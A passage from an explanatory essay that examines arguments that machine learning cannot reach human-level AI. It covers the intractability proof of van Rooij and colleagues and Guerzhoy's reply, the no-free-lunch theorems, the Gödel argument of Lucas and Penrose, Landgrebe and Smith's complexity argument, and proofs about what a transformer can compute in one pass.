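In the perfect case, a good program exists, so Ingenia's method must sometimes find one that beats chance. If it succeeds in one run out of ten, the probability of at least one success in 50 runs is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 99.5%. If that program is right 51% of the time, 160,000 test samples are enough to detect its advantage, because the standard error is an eighth of a percentage point. In the chance case, no candidate beats ½ by a detectable amount. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. No such method exists, so AI-by-Learning has no fast method.

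Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the claim to single capacities such as perception and language, because each also deals with an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because making the parts quickly and joining them quickly would be a fast way to make the whole, which they argue is impossible.

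### Which data does the proof cover?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' argument, which he says uses the symbol 𝒟 with two meanings. When they introduce the problem, 𝒟 describes what people do, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples.

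The proof requires the broader meaning because its first step gives Ingenia's method data from Perfect-vs-Chance. Nobody has shown that those data resemble human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour very well might learn nothing from them, and then there would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. If the situations are ImageNet's photographs and the behaviours are their labels, no step of the mathematics changes. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet networks have learned to do it better than a well-practised person. It's barely conceivable that they succeeded by luck, so Guerzhoy adds a task that is clearly tractable, telling dark pictures from bright ones. A picture is bright if its average pixel value is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the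 pixels and compare the result with one number, which it can learn from examples. The proof would make even this task intractable, so its result can't reflect the difficulty of the task it is applied to.

Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. Ciphers are the standard example. A short, efficient program uses a secret key to turn messages into coded text, but a learner that could work out the rule from samples would have broken the cipher.

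#### Easy cases of a hard problem

The mistake resembles one that people can make about the satisfiability problem, SAT. It consists of a list of conditions on variables that are each true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. SAT in general is believed to be intractable. But if no condition mentions more than two variables, a computer can solve it quickly. Take these three conditions:

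- *x* or *y* is true.
- *x* is false or *y* is true.
- *y* is false or *z* is true.

Suppose *y* is false. Then the first condition forces *x* to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is impossible. So *y* must be true, and the third condition then makes *z* true. The program can just follow consequences like these because each condition has only two variables, so ruling out one option forces the other. With three variables per condition, ruling out one option still leaves two, and the choices can multiply until there are too many to check.

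Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions, just as someone who called a particular list of conditions intractable "because SAT is" would have to show that the list was one of the hard ones. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a record of human chess moves follows the rules of chess, which exclude nearly every distribution that the proof allows.

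The same gap undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that Ingenia has perfect data and a low standard to meet, so a real engineer's task must be harder. But Ingenia's problem is harder in one respect, because it requires a method that works whatever the data are like, while a real engineer needs only one that works on data from people.

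Even if the proof were sound, it would not establish how much computation is needed for the situations people deal with, which have some finite complexity. Intractability describes how the effort grows as *n* increases, not how large it is at any given *n*.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof, but such a proof would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some property that makes it hard to learn, and nobody has one. One could try to argue that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, and Guerzhoy says a proof of this would be a very interesting result.

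A more promising approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People can follow procedures, including ciphers, so perhaps a record of everything people do contains patterns that no learner could find. But people need pen and paper for anything long, and the patterns may be much easier to learn if the record includes this working. Leaving it out makes the problem artificial. For example, some messages are coded with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that is used once. If the list is missing from the data, no machine could learn to predict the messages, but neither could a person without the list. AI Impacts' premise requires a machine to do what people can do with the same information, and a machine that has the list can decode the messages.

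People also mostly follow procedures that someone has written down. If the training data contain the code for a procedure, a learner doesn't have to reconstruct the procedure from its results.

Finally, the proof would have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Children pose a difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues because a child who observes other people for some years ends up behaving like them, so at least one physical process solves something very like Ingenia's problem. Evolution may have given children a head start, but that would mean a learner with the right bias can succeed where a general-purpose search would not. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find a bias that is good enough.

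#### Have the authors answered?

Van Rooij and Guest have restated the theorem without answering Guerzhoy's objection. In their 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they write that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that technology companies "won't even be able to get close", however much they spend.

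The closest thing to an answer is the original work's point that 𝒟 isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes too little. It still allows ciphers, as well as strings of symbols that no person would produce.

In a footnote to the restatement, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI may "predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks", and deny only that it can do so across all domains. This makes their position easier to reconcile with what AI can do, but harder to apply to images and writing, because the theorem gives no criterion for telling a circumscribed task from a full capacity. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is presumably well circumscribed. Fifteen minutes of open conversation, in which the people choose the topics, is much less so, and models have passed for human in that setting.

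#### The reply is not a proof of success

Guerzhoy shows that one argument for intractability fails, but human behaviour might still turn out to be a distribution that is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable should give an argument that a practical method exists. AI Impacts makes the weaker claim that it would be "somewhat surprising" if the necessary methods were out of reach, which is reasonable to believe without a proof.

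Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a reason to doubt that any repaired proof will be convincing. Arguments from intractability assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. But a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. However, one can avoid both conclusions by supposing that producing language is tractable, just as a short list of two-variable conditions is easy to solve although SAT in general is hard.

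### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, also seem to cast doubt on all learning from examples. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

A picture with two pixels, each black or white, is enough to show why. There are four such pictures. A rule that answers "yes" or "no" for each one can do so in 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 ways. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for the first three pictures in this table. Only two of the 16 rules fit what it has seen:

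| Picture | Rule A: at least one white pixel | Rule B: exactly one white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| black, black | no | no |
| black, white | yes | yes |
| white, black | yes | yes |
| white, white | **yes** | **no** |

The two remaining rules disagree about the fourth picture. If both are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. The same is true for every other set of answers for the first three pictures, because two rules always remain and they disagree about the fourth. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner therefore gets 50% on the unseen picture, whether it looks for simple patterns or avoids them.

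Learners can avoid this limit because real problems aren't equally likely. If rule A turns up nine times as often as rule B, a learner that prefers A is right about the fourth picture 90% of the time. This preference is an inductive bias, and it helps because it matches how often the rules occur. If B were nine times as common as A, the same learner would be right only 10% of the time.

Photographs have regularities that make some labelling rules more likely than others. For instance, neighbouring pixels are usually related. Convolutional networks are designed around this regularity, while transformers learn it from data. A learner that had to treat every rule for labelling pictures as equally likely could only memorise its examples.

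Even if the world follows short rules, a learner can find them only if its bias suits their structure. A cipher, for example, follows a short rule that no practical learner can find. No theorem guarantees this fit for human vision or writing, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The results so far are encouraging, since networks do far better than chance on photographs and sentences they have never seen.

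### Is the mind more than a computer?

A different argument is that no computer could match a human mind, whatever it learned. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it from 1989 on. *Learning in brain and machine* summarizes its conclusion as a suggestion that the mind is not a formal logical system.

The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any formal system *F* (a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply) that covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write a statement *G* about numbers that is true if and only if *F* has no proof of it. If *F* proved *G*, then *G* would be false, and proving this falsehood would lead to a contradiction in *F*. Since *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, so *G* is true.

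A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, but a computer limited to *F* can't prove it. Lucas and Penrose conclude that the mathematician is not equivalent to any such computer.

The usual reply is that the mathematician knows less than this suggests. What Gödel's reasoning establishes is

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G,$$

and *F* can prove that too. To know *G* itself, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. For a simple system this may be obvious. But the argument needs a system that captures everything a human mathematician can prove, and such a system would be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent. (People do contradict themselves, so perhaps it wouldn't be.) A machine that was allowed to trust the consistency of *F* could add *G* to its axioms as easily as a person could.

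Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computation. No such argument has won general acceptance, whereas computer scientists accept Turing's proof that no general method can compute whether a program will stop. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose also holds that thinking may follow some physical process that no ordinary computer can carry out. That is a claim about physics and the brain, and Gödel's theorem is not evidence for it.

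AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute Lucas and Penrose, because their argument concerns truths that a given formal system can't prove. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the sort of thing a formal system can produce. The argument also has little bearing on images and writing, since recognising a dog or finishing a story doesn't require seeing that an unprovable statement is true. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematical insight, AI Impacts' premise about these two tasks could still hold.

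### Is conversation too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument concerns language much more directly. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can model the human mind mathematically. As Rapaport (2023) explains their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require a model that predicts what the brain does. They hold that nobody can build such a model because the brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot predict complex systems.

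Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex, roughly, if its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two and averaging over time and place loses information. They think conversation is a clear case. Speakers draw on shared knowledge, the words limit what each speaker could mean, and both keep forming and interpreting sentences according to what they intend at that moment. Those intentions can change with every reply, so past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones. They conclude that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

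Rapaport objects that this shows at most a practical difficulty with today's mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model". To show impossibility, they would need to prove that no other type could exist, and they don't. Much of their conclusion also follows from their definition, which comes close to calling a system complex if nobody can predict it. Experts on complex systems whom they cite disagree with them and describe such systems as algorithmic.

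Rapaport also questions whether a machine has to predict a conversation to take part in one. People can't predict what their friends will say next, but they can reply to it. A partial, imperfect model might be enough for a machine to reply too. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, whereas AI Impacts' premise compares machines with people. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so a car could drive better than people do and still fail Landgrebe and Smith's test.

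A machine probably doesn't need to emulate the brain, for a similar reason. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. People also vary, so there is no single human brain to copy, and a machine only has to perform within the human range.

Language models offer a test of these claims that was barely available when Landgrebe and Smith wrote. If no adequate training material for conversation existed, models trained on text should have failed as soon as people said something new, but GPT-5 passed for human in fifteen-minute Turing tests in which the judges could say whatever they liked. The models assign probabilities to possible next tokens, which is enough to produce a sensible reply without predicting exactly what a person will say. Attention also lets each new token depend on the whole conversation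 that fits in the model's input, not only on the last step or two.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that fifteen minutes of chat doesn't show mastery of language. Models' continuing trouble with long stories is better evidence for their view. But they also hold that mastery of language is sufficient for general intelligence, which makes it a very demanding standard. Current models converse fluently but miscount stacked blocks and fail to pick up laundry. Either these models haven't mastered language in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, or mastering it isn't sufficient for general intelligence. If they haven't mastered it, a machine could write as well as most people without meeting Landgrebe and Smith's standard, so their argument would not count against AI Impacts' premise about writing.

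### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Proofs about the current design itself are much more solid. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it processes all the positions in a layer at the same time, so each new token takes the same number of sequential steps however long the input is. This limits what a transformer can compute before it produces a token.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in 2023. They considered transformers whose internal numbers have realistic precision, meaning that the number of digits grows only slowly with the length of the input. They proved that a simple kind of circuit can compute anything such a transformer can compute in one pass. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called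 TC⁰. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that many easy-looking problems lie outside it.

One of those problems amounts to working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after someone rearranges them many times. If the common belief about TC⁰ is right, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for sequences of rearrangements of every length.

A person would keep track of the cups after each move. With cups A to E and three swaps, the record looks like this:

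| Move | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| Swap positions 1 and 5 | E D C A B |

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next move. If a transformer writes these lines out, each token becomes part of its input, and the whole network runs again to produce the next one. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers runs through 100,000 layers in sequence, without any change to the network itself.

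Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much this helps. The more a transformer can write, the more problems lie within its reach:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a suitable transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Slightly more |
| A number proportional to the input's length | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups |
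| A number that grows as a power of the input's length | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in such a time |

The change in the last row removes the barrier for practically every problem that anyone would call tractable. It is a small change and was already in use before the August 2022 cutoff for current methods. The earlier proof covers only a single pass, and anyone who took it as a limit on transformers in general would have badly underestimated what they could do.

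Even for one pass, the limit may have little effect at ordinary lengths. Two moves in a row amount to one combined move, so a network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then pair the results, and so on, reducing 1,024 moves to one in ten rounds. A transformer with a few dozen layers might therefore have enough depth for any game that people would play. The theorem still applies because the sequence can always be made longer. No such shortcut is known for some other problems, such as a long chain of calculations where each uses the result of the last. The only known general method is to do them in order, so writing out the steps matters much more there.

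These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Guerzhoy separates the two questions and finds that surprisingly many arguments against language models are about learning, even when they seem to be about what a network can represent. For example, critics have compared language models with n-gram models, older programs that predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may lie too far back. This proven limit doesn't apply to a transformer, which can look at every digit in its input. Whether it adds correctly depends mainly on what it has learned and whether it writes out the carrying steps.

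Writing out steps helps with images only if the model can get the right information from the picture. The table of cups works because the moves are given as text. A model that misreads a crossing in a picture of tangled lines writes down the mistake and bases its later steps on it, unless it looks at the picture again.
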